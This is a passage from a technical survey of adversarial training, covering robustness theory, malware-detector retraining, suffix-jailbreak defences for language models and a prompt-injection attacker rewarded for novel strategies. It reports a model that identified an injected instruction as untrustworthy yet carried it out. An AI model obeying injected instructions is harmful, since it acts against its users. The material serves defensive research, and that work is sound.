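### Covering the data as well as the changes

The covers above protect only the training examples, but as robust overfitting shows, a defence can hold on those and fail on new inputs.

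In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) assume that realistic inputs vary in only $k$ ways, far fewer than the $d$ dimensions of the input space. Handwritten digits, for instance, differ in slant and thickness, but most combinations of 784 pixel values don't look like digits. The data then lie on a $k$-dimensional sheet, and an attacker can push an input off the sheet in any of the other $d-k$ directions.

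Let $R$ be the distance from the data to the ideal boundary, which runs midway between the classes. Suppose training makes the model correct within $R$ of every training example. If every realistic input lies within $\delta$ of a training example of its own class, an attacked input lies within $\delta+\epsilon$ of one. The model therefore resists all changes up to $\epsilon$ if

$$\delta \;\le\; R-\epsilon$$

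The number of training examples needed for this grows exponentially with $k$, but it doesn't depend on $d$.

The result is much worse if the model is correct only within $\epsilon$ of each training example, which is all that training on changes up to $\epsilon$ aims for. For example, if $\epsilon = 1$, about 225 balls of radius $\epsilon$ cover a flat square with sides of length 20. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula shows that covering everything within a distance of 1 from the square in $d$ dimensions takes at least $200d/\pi$ balls, which is about 50,000 when $d = 784$.

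This is a statement about volume, and a model can be correct outside the balls. To test whether networks are correct there, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained several with PGD on 450 examples from two parallel squares a distance of 2 apart. Attacks smaller than the training limit still succeeded, and they became easier to find as the number of dimensions rose. The networks became more robust when the number of examples was raised to 1,682 and then 6,498.

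A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, did better with only 450 examples, and it is proven here to resist every change up to about 0.75. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, on flat sheets like these, a classifier guaranteed to be correct only within $R$ of its training examples can need at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many examples as a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is a factor of 1,024 for $k = 20$.

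The advantage is less clear on real images. On handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour classifier resisted attacks calculated on a PGD-trained network about as well as the network did, and better when the changes were large. An attack designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier fooled it, though the network resisted it.

### When the defender needs more original data

In some problems, no number of attacks on the existing examples is enough. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of data in which each example consists of $d$ noisy measurements. A typical measurement averages about +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of size $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$. Each measurement reveals little about the class, but all $d$ together reveal enough that a classifier trained on one example can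 classify new examples with 99% accuracy.

Now let an attacker shift every measurement by up to $\epsilon$. A simple classifier averages $n$ training examples and uses the result as its weights. A rough calculation shows how many examples it needs:

1. The true difference between the classes contributes about $d$ to the score of a new example.
2. Each weight is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, because it comes from only $n$ noisy examples.
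3. The attacker shifts each measurement against its weight. When the errors dominate the weights, this lowers the score by about $\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.
4. The classifier survives if this loss is smaller than $d$, which requires $n$ to be larger than about $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, or $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ up to a constant.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/4. They also prove that no learning method can manage with many fewer, because any classifier learned from fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples is wrong on nearly half of the attacked inputs. If the number of dimensions rises a hundredfold, the number of examples needed rises about tenfold.

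The attack in the proof uses one fixed shift for each class, calculated from the training data, and doesn't adapt to the classifier. The defender doesn't have enough information about the classes themselves, so recomputing attacks on the same few examples can't help.

The structure of the data can remove this problem. In a second model, every measurement is exactly +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either black or white. Rounding each measurement to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training example is again enough. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step to networks greatly reduced the number of these images they needed. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where the colours vary continuously.

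### Blind spots

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for gaps in the coverage of real images by measuring the average distance from each test image to its nearest training images. They compared features extracted by a neural network, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two images look alike. On CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network was steadily less robust on test images farther from their nearest training images.

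Zhang and colleagues then created gaps deliberately by multiplying every pixel value in images of digits by a number close to 1 and adding a number close to 0, which slightly changes the contrast or makes the background grey. People could still read the digits easily, and PGD-trained networks classified them almost as accurately as before, but small adversarial changes to the adjusted images fooled the networks. They call these gaps blind spots, and also found them in networks with mathematical guarantees, since those guarantees also come from a limited set of training images.

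Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment and the adversarial change together can exceed the limit used in training, so the attack doesn't contradict the original robustness claim but shows how narrow it was. They also estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's ordinary test images are in blind spots. That is close to the share of test images on which attacks succeed, so the estimate may describe the network's failures more than it explains them. The link between robustness and distance from the training data is stronger evidence, though distant images may also be harder for other reasons.

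### A known list of possible changes

Sometimes the defender can list everything the attacker might do to an input. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, study an attacker with at most $k$ known ways to change each input. They ask how many original examples a defender needs if training uses all $k$ changes to each of them. Their answer is

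$$n = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta^2}\Bigl(k\log k\cdot V+\log\frac{1}{\delta}\Bigr)\right)$$

With this many examples, the error under attack on new inputs is within $\eta$ of the error on the training set, except with probability $\delta$. The VC dimension $V$ measures how flexible the models are, as the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible combination. Raising $k$ from 10 to 100 makes $k\log k$ about 20 times as large.

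Training is a repeated game, much like the one McMahan and colleagues solved for their robot. In each round, the defender trains a model on a weighted mixture of the possible changes, then gives more weight to the changes that fooled it. The final defence is a random mixture of these models. For a given training set, the number of rounds grows only with $\log k$, where $k$ is the number of possible changes, so going from 10 changes to 1,000 triples the number of rounds.

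The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but far fewer may be needed. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) notes that a finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning, though some classes of models can be learned robustly without one. It also notes that the gap between the proven upper and lower limits on the number of examples may be infinite. This kind of theory can show that a problem is solvable, but it can't yet give a defender a precise number of examples to aim for.

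### An unknown threat model and a perfect attacker

Defenders often can't list every change an attacker could make to an input. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, instead assume access to a perfect attacker. Given a model and an example, this attacker either returns a change that fools the model or guarantees that none exists. Their simplest method is iterated retraining, which updates the model after every successful attack and stops when the attacker fails on every training example in a full pass.

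If some model in the class resists every allowed attack, the number of successful attacks before the method stops is at most the Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner when the learner sees one example at a time and finds out the right answer after each.

Suppose a detector flags programs that score above a cutoff, and one of 1,000 possible cutoffs is right for every allowed disguise. A learner that always tries the middle of the remaining cutoffs eliminates at least half of them with each mistake, so it makes at most nine mistakes. If it only moved the cutoff just below the latest attack, it might make 999. Montasser and colleagues' lower limit implies that, for some threat models, an attacker can force any learner to make at least five mistakes.

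One-shot retraining can't do this halving, because each new cutoff depends on the result of testing the previous one. A thousand attacks on the old detector may show only that its cutoff was too high, unless one of them happens to be the strongest disguise.

If the cutoff can take any value on a continuous scale, the halving may never end, and no fixed number of attacks is enough for every threat model. Montasser and colleagues prove that this kind of learning works for every threat model only if the Littlestone dimension is finite. Their second method needs fewer original examples but may need exponentially more calls to the attacker.

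The Littlestone dimension also limits how many times an adaptive attacker can succeed after a model is deployed, provided the defender discovers every successful attack, learns the correct label and updates the model each time. This again assumes that a fully robust model exists.

A real defender has only an imperfect attacker to work with. In that case, Montasser and colleagues can guarantee a low error rate only against future attacks from the same attacker, and only if it doesn't learn or change. Their theory also requires learning methods that are hard to run on large neural networks.

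### Short suffixes that protect against long ones

The most encouraging result here concerns jailbreaks that add a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Longer suffixes give an attacker more ways to succeed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ suffixes of 20 tokens and more than $10^{540}$ of 120. Training on long suffixes also takes a lot of compute, because the defender has to search for them.

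Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that short suffixes can be enough. In their theory, protection depends on the ratio

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where $M_{\text{train}}$ is the length of the suffixes in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length the attacker uses. An attacker who makes the suffix four times as long only forces the defender to double the length used in training.

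They prove this for a much simpler system than a chatbot. A one-layer transformer with linear attention receives $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and has to predict the answer to a new one. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can change the inputs of each by a limited amount, in place of choosing tokens. After adversarial training, the expected error under attack is at most

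$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of each input. The last fraction is the ratio above raised to the fourth power.

The proof assumes that the suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and that the size of the allowed changes grows as $\sqrt{d}$. It also analyses training on an upper bound of the true loss, because the bound is easier to handle. Keeping the ratio constant stops the last term from growing when the attacker uses longer suffixes, but the term may still be large because of the factor $N^2$. The formula is therefore better for predicting how protection changes with suffix length than for predicting how strong that protection will be.

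Fu and colleagues tested the prediction on five public language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained each model against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that uses gradients to choose tokens, with suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests. When GCG was also the test attack, its success rate rose with the ratio in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. For Vicuna-7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

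The experiments support the general pattern better than they support the exact square root. Attack success would probably also correlate with the plain ratio of attack length to training suffix length, since longer attacks are stronger and longer training suffixes protect more.

The results were less consistent for other methods of finding suffixes. Two attacks hardly ever worked after training, so length made little difference. For two more, BEAST and GCQ, the success rate followed the ratio in some models but not others. Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not prepare a model for unfamiliar ones.

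They also tested two attacks that don't use suffixes. DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional scene, stopped working once the training suffixes were 20 tokens long. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, was harder to stop. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% after training on 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training on 50-token ones. Training on longer suffixes extends coverage within the family of suffix attacks, which doesn't include PAIR.

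## Which kinds of attack the training data must include

Training on suffixes gave only partial protection against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request, and nine rounds of training left KataGo vulnerable to new versions of the cyclic attack. Both defenders had plenty of examples, but they were too similar. An attack missing from the training data may still fail if it exploits a weakness that training on other attacks has already fixed. Researchers have checked this for images, malware and prompt injections by training on some attacks and testing on others.

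### Small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places

Most of the image classifiers described so far were trained on changes limited at each pixel. A threat model can instead limit the total change across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a common limit on this total is 12, with colour values running from 0 to 1. An attacker can then switch 12 of the image's 3,072 colour values from 0 to 1. Each of those changes is about 32 times as large as a limit of 8/255 allows, so PGD training with that limit never produces anything similar.

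In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested adversarially trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using 32 attacks of five kinds. Robustness to one kind of attack didn't always carry over to another, and sometimes made the network more vulnerable to it.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier has to separate two classes using one strong measurement and 10,000 weak ones. The strong measurement is always +1 in the first class and −1 in the second. The weak ones average +0.04 in the first class and −0.04 in the second, but each has random noise of about 1. The weak measurements alone are enough to separate the classes, because the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds them up.

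One attacker can shift every measurement by up to 0.08, which reverses the weak measurements but barely affects the strong one, so a classifier that uses only the strong measurement resists this attack. Another attacker can make changes that total 2, which is enough to reverse the strong measurement with a single large change but makes no noticeable difference to the weak ones. A classifier that uses only the weak measurements resists that change.

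No classifier can resist both attacks. Suppose the strong measurement is +1 and the weak ones average −0.04. The input could belong to the first class, with its weak measurements reversed, or to the second class, with its strong measurement reversed. The two cases look identical, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. If both classes and both attacks are equally common, no classifier can be right more than half the time, even after training on both attacks.

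Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that making a network more robust to one kind of change in its input can make it less robust to another. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained on several kinds of change were less robust to each kind than networks trained on that kind alone.

On real images, a better training attack recovers some of the lost accuracy. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against an attack that tries three kinds of change at every step and keeps the one that raises the training loss most. The network classified 47.0% of images correctly when an attacker could choose any of the three, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

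A defender can also fine-tune a network that already resists one kind of attack so that it resists others. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning of Robust Classifiers*, did this with only three more passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. But Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that plain fine-tuning on a new attack weakens the defence against earlier ones. They reduced this loss by adding a training penalty on how far an attack moves the network's outputs.

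### Varied and repetitive attacks on malware detectors

McFadden and colleagues compared two ways of generating training attacks on seven Android malware detectors. The detectors read 10,000 yes-or-no features of an app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. The attacker disguises a malicious app by adding code from harmless apps, choosing from 3,143 pieces. Because the attacker only adds code, the malware still works.

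The first attacker, APG, is greedy. It ranks pieces of code by how much each lowers the detector's score and adds them in that order, so it keeps using the same small group. The second, REPLICANT, is a model that learns by trial and error which piece to add next. It tries many combinations while it learns, and McFadden and colleagues add every successful disguise from that period to the training data.

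They put each detector through fifteen rounds of retraining against one of the attackers, then tested it against both. The attackers could see the detector's scores. The table gives the share of malicious apps that got through, averaged over the seven detectors:

| Attacks used in training | Tested with REPLICANT | Tested with APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

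The detectors trained on REPLICANT resisted APG better than those trained on APG itself. REPLICANT attacks succeeded against the APG-trained detectors almost two thirds of the time.

The difference was larger for some detectors, including a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. After training on APG, it let through 7.8% of APG's disguised apps and 77.4% of REPLICANT's. A defender who tested it only with the attack used in training would have thought it was fairly safe. After the same training, a simple linear detector still let through almost all of both attackers' apps.

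But training on varied attacks did not always work better. A detector called HCC let through 51.2% of APG's apps after training on REPLICANT, slightly more than the 46.6% after training on APG. Training another detector, DeepDrebin, on APG rather than REPLICANT made it slightly better against APG and slightly worse against REPLICANT.

McFadden and colleagues attribute REPLICANT's advantage to the variety of its attacks, which is plausible. But REPLICANT is also the stronger attacker, and the two methods didn't use the same number of training examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from variety alone.

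### When the attacker gains new options

McFadden and colleagues also repeated the fifteen rounds with only half the pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half got past detectors trained on REPLICANT 8.7% of the time. The researchers then gave the attacker the remaining pieces in five steps, without retraining the detectors. With the full set, REPLICANT got through 91.3% of the time.

Detectors trained on APG did worse at every step than those trained on REPLICANT's varied attacks, but the gap nearly disappeared by the end. With half the pieces, REPLICANT's success rate was 49.5% against detectors trained on APG, about 41 percentage points higher than against those trained on REPLICANT. With all the pieces, it was 96.1% against detectors trained on APG, only about 5 points higher.

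All these attacks hide malware by adding harmless code, so a person would probably group them together, but the detectors seem to have learned something narrower. Retraining can teach a detector to stop relying on the features that attackers have used while it keeps relying on the others, as in the example with twelve weak points. Including a variety of modifications in training doesn't make up for leaving others out entirely.

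### Ordinary accuracy and later updates

Training on varied attacks also made the detectors worse at ordinary malware detection, at least at first. McFadden and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct, on a scale up to 100. In the first month after training, the original detectors averaged 80.4, compared with 77.3 for those trained on APG and 74.8 for those trained on REPLICANT. One linear detector's score fell from 78.7 to 60.8.

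The difference reversed over a longer period. Malware and ordinary apps change so quickly that the original detectors averaged only 26.7 over three years. The detectors trained on REPLICANT averaged 29.5, perhaps because training on disguised apps also made them better at handling some of the changes.

Detectors in use need regular updates anyway, and updates can undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues simulated monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps. They tested the detectors with an attacker that had trained at the beginning and did not adapt afterwards:

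| Detector | Average F1 over three years | Attacks that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Trained on REPLICANT, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Trained on REPLICANT, ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Trained on REPLICANT, updates with new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates made the detectors much more accurate but also made old attacks work again. Adding one round of newly generated attacks to each update prevented most of that. These success rates measure how well a detector retains a defence, and a new attacker might do much better. They aren't comparable with the 9.9% above, which came from an attacker that trained against the finished detector.

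### Training on attacks that could not happen

REPLICANT's disguises are realistic because each corresponds to an app that still works. Realistic attacks can be slow to produce. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) measured an average of 45 seconds for one disguised Windows program, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD, in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. But PGD only changes the numbers that a detector reads, and often no working program could produce the new numbers.

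Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether the cheap attacks could replace the realistic ones in training. They did this for botnet traffic, which comes from infected computers under an attacker's control, for text and for Windows malware. The realistic traffic attack, FENCE, keeps related measurements consistent, so that sending more packets also means sending more bytes. The realistic text attack, TextFooler, replaces words with synonyms, while the unrealistic one misspells them. The realistic malware attack, AIMED, edits a program and runs it in isolation to check that it still works. The table gives the share of realistic attacks that the models classified correctly, for one dataset of each type:

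| Data | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Training on unrealistic examples protected the botnet traffic detector completely, but it helped only a little for tweets and made almost no difference for Windows malware. Using four times as many unrealistic examples didn't improve the results for text or malware. For malware, 1,500 realistic examples helped far more than 6,000 unrealistic ones.

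Dyrmishi and colleagues' explanation is that a substitute attack has to change an input in a similar direction and by a similar amount as the realistic attack it replaces. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity between realistic and unrealistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware. The sizes of the changes also matched fairly well for traffic and text. For malware, AIMED's changes were on average about 42 times as large as the distance from the original program to the nearest harmless one, while PGD's were only 0.02 times that distance.

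In the botnet example, both attacks relied mostly on one measurement, the number of bytes sent from port 443. Training on impossible changes to that measurement therefore fixed the same weakness that the possible changes exploited.

Realism alone doesn't make an attack useful for training, either. Another malware attack in the study followed all the file-format rules that Dyrmishi and colleagues had written down, but a detector trained on it still caught only 75.8% of AIMED's programs. The attack mostly changed one small group of features.

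The explanation rests on only three types of data, and for text, similarity in direction and size did not give full protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's changes also spread more widely across the model's internal representation of the text, reaching areas that misspellings don't. For malware, PGD may have failed partly because the detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so they ran PGD on a neural network instead. But two attacks that don't need gradients did no better.

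Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found an even larger gap on Android. One of their detectors, MaMaDroid, examines how the parts of an app call one another, and the realistic attacks evade it by moving code around. It caught none of the disguised apps, either originally or after retraining on two attacks that changed only its feature values. After retraining on the realistic attacks, it caught 77% of the apps disguised by one method and 96% of those disguised by the other. The retraining attacks came from only 40 malicious apps.

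The results are more mixed for detectors that read the raw bytes of a Windows program. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) studied three attacks. One rewrites instructions in an equivalent form, one moves code elsewhere in the file, and one changes or adds bytes in parts that never run. Each attack uses the detector's gradients to choose which changes to make.

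Training on weaker, faster versions of the attacks protected the detector, but training on randomly chosen changes of the same types did not, even though those changes were just as realistic. In the best cases, training on the weaker attacks reduced the success rate from 90% to 5% for attacks that move code, from 26% to 6% for attacks that rewrite instructions, and from 84% to 30% for attacks that change unused bytes. It also reduced the success of attacks that were missing from training, by up to 65%.

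Lucas and colleagues also trained on an attack that overwrites the most influential bytes regardless of whether the program would still run. This gave some protection against all three realistic attacks. A follow-up paper, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes that kind of training as promising and faster, but far less effective.

Training on three attacks at once gave the best overall result, protecting the detector against each about as well as the best training for that attack alone. The trade-off that Tramèr and Boneh found in images is therefore not inevitable. But one pass through the training data took between one and ten days, even with more than 140 programs generating attacks in parallel on thirteen servers.

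### An attacker that settles on two templates

If realistic attacks work best, a defender might train a model to generate them. Language models make this fairly easy for prompt injections, but training an attacker only to succeed doesn't reward variety. When He and colleagues trained an attacker against Qwen3-4B, they rewarded it if Qwen3-4B both carried out the injected instruction and finished the user's task. Once the attacker found a wording that worked, training made similar wordings more likely and other approaches rarer, and its attacks became concentrated on two templates.

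Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on these attacks reduced the success of a new adaptive search. But the success rate of one family of static injections that was missing from the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or about 21 more of the 420 test cases. The model also completed fewer ordinary tasks when it was not under attack, down from 61.9% before fine-tuning to 49.5% after.

The average over the five static families left out of the training set still fell, but it overstates the protection against unfamiliar attacks. Two of those families were templates that the attacker had rediscovered, so the model had in effect trained on them, and part of the improvement came from those two.

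### Rewarding the attacker for new strategies

He and colleagues' own defence, RETA, gives the attacker an extra reward for strategies that it hasn't used before. Counting different wordings wouldn't work, because an attacker could reword the same trick forever. The reward instead compares descriptions of how each injection works:

1. A language model reads the injection and writes a short description of its strategy, such as pretending that the user's task is already finished.
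2. Another model turns the description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system tries to rebuild this vector by combining a few entries from a dictionary of 32 known strategies.
4. A judge model reads the descriptions of those entries and rates how fully they explain the new injection, from 1 to 5.
5. The attacker gets a larger reward the less the dictionary explains.

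If the rating is $s$, the reward for variety is

$$r = 1-\frac{s-1}{4}$$

An injection that the dictionary fully explains is rated $s=5$ and earns no reward, while one rated $s=2$ earns 0.75. Every 50 training steps, the system adds successful injections rated 1 or 2 to its archive and builds a new dictionary. The attacker then earns little for repeating a trick that once earned a high reward.

The dictionary itself comes from solving

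$$\min_{V,A}\;\frac{1}{2}\lVert X-VA\rVert_F^2+\alpha\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|$$

The columns of $X$ are the vectors of the archived descriptions, the columns of $V$ are the dictionary entries, and $A$ records how much of each entry goes into each description. The first term keeps the combinations of entries close to the description vectors. The second term, whose strength depends on $\alpha$, limits each description to a few entries. Similar injections therefore tend to share entries, and an injection that combines two tricks can use an entry for each.

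To test the reward for variety, He and colleagues divided the attacker's training into five phases and trained a new model to resist the attacks from each phase. They tested these models with a family of injections missing from training. With the reward, that family's success rate fell from 50% after the first phase to 20% after the last. Without the reward, it rose from 20% to 25%.

The direction of change favours the reward, but the final results are only five percentage points apart. The attacker with the reward started from a much worse position, so much of its improvement was catching up. He and colleagues also measured how well a fixed dictionary of older attacks explained the new ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.66 with the reward and rose from 0.80 to 0.86 without it, so the reward did make the new attacks less like the older ones.

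RETA combines these attacks with another change to training. Before each action, the model has to reason about whether the action follows from the user's request. The table shows what each part contributed for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | Static attacks left out of training | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Varied generated attacks | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
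| Varied generated attacks and reasoning | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Generated attacks were much better training data than static ones. The table doesn't include attacks generated without the reward for variety, so it can't show how much the reward contributed. The adaptive results again come from only 40 cases, so the last two rows represent seven and three successful attacks. Across six adaptive attacks, RETA reduced the average success rate from 32.1% to 2.9%, compared with 12.5% for MetaSecAlign.

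The reasoning may partly make up for attacks missing from the training data. When He and colleagues added it to their earlier fine-tuning, the success rate of the adaptive search fell from 40.0% to 27.5%. An attacker can reword an injection in countless ways but can't change what the user asked for, so a model that checks its actions against the request has less need to recognise each kind of injection. The check isn't reliable yet. In some of the remaining failures, the model identified the injected instruction as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

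### Leaving out one family at a time

A defender can estimate how well the training data covers unfamiliar attacks by pretending that a known family is unfamiliar. The procedure resembles the tests above, but goes through every family in turn:

1. Sort the known attacks into families according to how they work.
2. Remove one family from the training data and retrain the model from the same starting point.
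3. Search for new attacks from that family against the retrained model.
4. Put the family back and repeat the test with the next one.

The success rate alone can be misleading, since some families are weak even before retraining. Let $b$ be a family's success rate before any retraining, $h$ its success rate after retraining without that family, and $f$ its success rate after retraining with it. If $f$ is lower than $b$, the share of the possible improvement that came from other families is

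$$g=\frac{b-h}{b-f}$$

A value of 1 means the other families protected the model as well as the missing one would have. A value of 0 means they gave no protection, and a negative value means they made the model more vulnerable.

Berger and colleagues ran a similar but harsher test on the Android detector Drebin, training on one attack at a time and testing on four. Two of the attacks change the app's code, either by hiding suspicious function calls and addresses or by encrypting text. The other two hide the permissions that an app requests, either all of them or a random selection. The table gives the share of disguised apps that Drebin caught:

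| Test attack | Before retraining | Trained on hidden calls | Trained on encrypted text | Trained on all permissions | Trained on random permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden calls | 65% | 90% | 86% | 80% | 94% |
| Encrypted text | 80% | 84% | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| All permissions | 42% | 75% | 51% | 88% | 87% |
| Random permissions | 47% | 71% | 47% | 89% | 88% |

The attack that hides all permissions evaded Drebin 58% of the time before retraining and 12% after Drebin trained on it. Training on hidden calls instead reduced the rate from 58% to 25%, so $g = 33/46$, or about 0.72. Training on encrypted text gave a $g$ of only about 0.20. In a neural-network version of Drebin, training on encrypted text made the permission attack more successful, and $g$ was about −0.37.

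Step 1 has to group related attacks into one family so that they are left out of the training data together. If a defender treated the two permission attacks as separate families, training on the random version would give $g = 45/46$ for the other, or about 0.98. That would look like excellent protection against an unfamiliar attack, but the two attacks are almost the same. The defender should also check the attacks that the training attacker generates, because they can bring back a family that the defender meant to leave out, as happened with He and colleagues' two templates.

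The lowest value of $g$ is more informative than the average, because an attacker can choose the least protected family. Even a high value for every family may be too optimistic, because the four attacks on Drebin don't adapt to the detector and Berger and colleagues tested each on only 100 malicious apps. The procedure also can't include a family nobody has thought of.

### Estimating how much is still missing

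The Good-Turing estimate can help with attack families that haven't appeared yet. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind missing from the sample. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a defender collects $n$ successful attacks from one attacker and sorts them into families. If $N_1$ of those families appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the attacker's next successful attack comes from a new family is

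$$\hat{U}=\frac{N_1}{n}$$

For example, if 14 of 200 successful attacks are the only ones of their family, the estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

If we remove each of the 200 attacks in turn and check whether its family appears among the other 199, the family is missing in exactly 14 cases. Each of those 14 attacks, 7% of the total, would have been unfamiliar to a defender who had collected all the others.

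The same argument works in algebra. Suppose that each new attack belongs to family $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently of the earlier attacks. The chance that family $j$ appears exactly once among $n$ attacks is $np_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all families and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)^{n-1}$$

The right-hand side is exactly the chance that a new attack belongs to a family that did not appear in the previous $n-1$ attacks. The defender doesn't need to know how many families exist or how common they are.

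The estimate is rough for a sample of this size. If ten other families appear exactly twice, its standard error is about 3 percentage points by a standard approximation, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 13%. Even 7% can be a serious gap. If the attacker produces 20 more attacks in the same way, there is about a 77% chance ($1-0.93^{20}$) that at least one comes from a new family. That attack might not beat the retrained model, but the defender has no direct evidence that it would fail.

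The estimate also depends on what counts as a family. If every new wording counts as a separate family, all 200 attacks could be unique and the estimate would be 100%, whereas it could be zero if all persuasive text counts as one family. A useful rule is to group two attacks together only if training on either one protects the model against the other, which the defender can check with the value $g$ above.

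### Why the estimate fails when the attacker changes

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. After retraining, attacks come from $Q(\theta_1)$ instead of $Q(\theta_0)$, and a family that was rare before may become common because other families have stopped working.

A repetitive attacker can also make coverage look complete. If He and colleagues' first attacker had produced 200 injections from its two templates, with many from each, no family would have appeared only once, so the estimate would have been zero. That would have been roughly right for that attacker, but an injection from another family still succeeded about 31% of the time against the model trained on the first attacker's injections.

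More effort from the same kind of attacker can have a similar effect. When McFadden and colleagues doubled their attacker's training every five rounds, the number of new disguised apps fell from 16,209 in the first round to 541 in the tenth, then jumped to 3,444 in the eleventh, just after a doubling. These are counts of individual apps, not families, but an estimate based on the tenth round could not have predicted the jump.

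New options are even harder to predict. McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on attacks that used half of the pieces of code, and those attacks contained no information about the other half.

A high estimate is therefore more useful than a low one, because if even an unchanged attacker keeps producing new families, the training data is incomplete. A low estimate means only that the defender has covered most of what that attacker does, so the defender should repeat the test on the retrained model with different attackers.

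## When retraining is worth doing

Retraining can be worthwhile even if a determined attacker can still find attacks that work. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what attackers can change, how much effort they will put in and how quickly the defender can respond.

### Attackers who reuse a known tool

Retraining against a published attack tool can stop attackers who run that tool instead of inventing their own attack. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed this for detectors of malicious PDF files. The paper's main attack tool, EvadeML, repeatedly deletes, inserts and swaps parts of a PDF. It opens each version in an isolated environment to check that the malware still works, and keeps the versions the detector rates least suspicious.

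EvadeML got 84 of 100 test files past a detector called SL2013. Tong and colleagues then ran EvadeML on 40 other malicious files, retrained the detector on the results and repeated the cycle. After ten rounds, EvadeML could no longer disguise any of the 40 files. When run again on the 100 test files, it got only four through, and the detector was about as accurate on ordinary files as before. EvadeML became less effective only after about six rounds, so one round would not have been enough.

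The protection didn't extend to MalGAN, a tool that trains a neural network to add harmless features to malware. Most of the detectors retrained on EvadeML caught none of the malware MalGAN disguised. Ten rounds therefore help a lot against attackers who keep using EvadeML but very little against those who can switch tools. The Gemini researchers found a similar difference between replayed attacks and new searches.

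### Few possible changes

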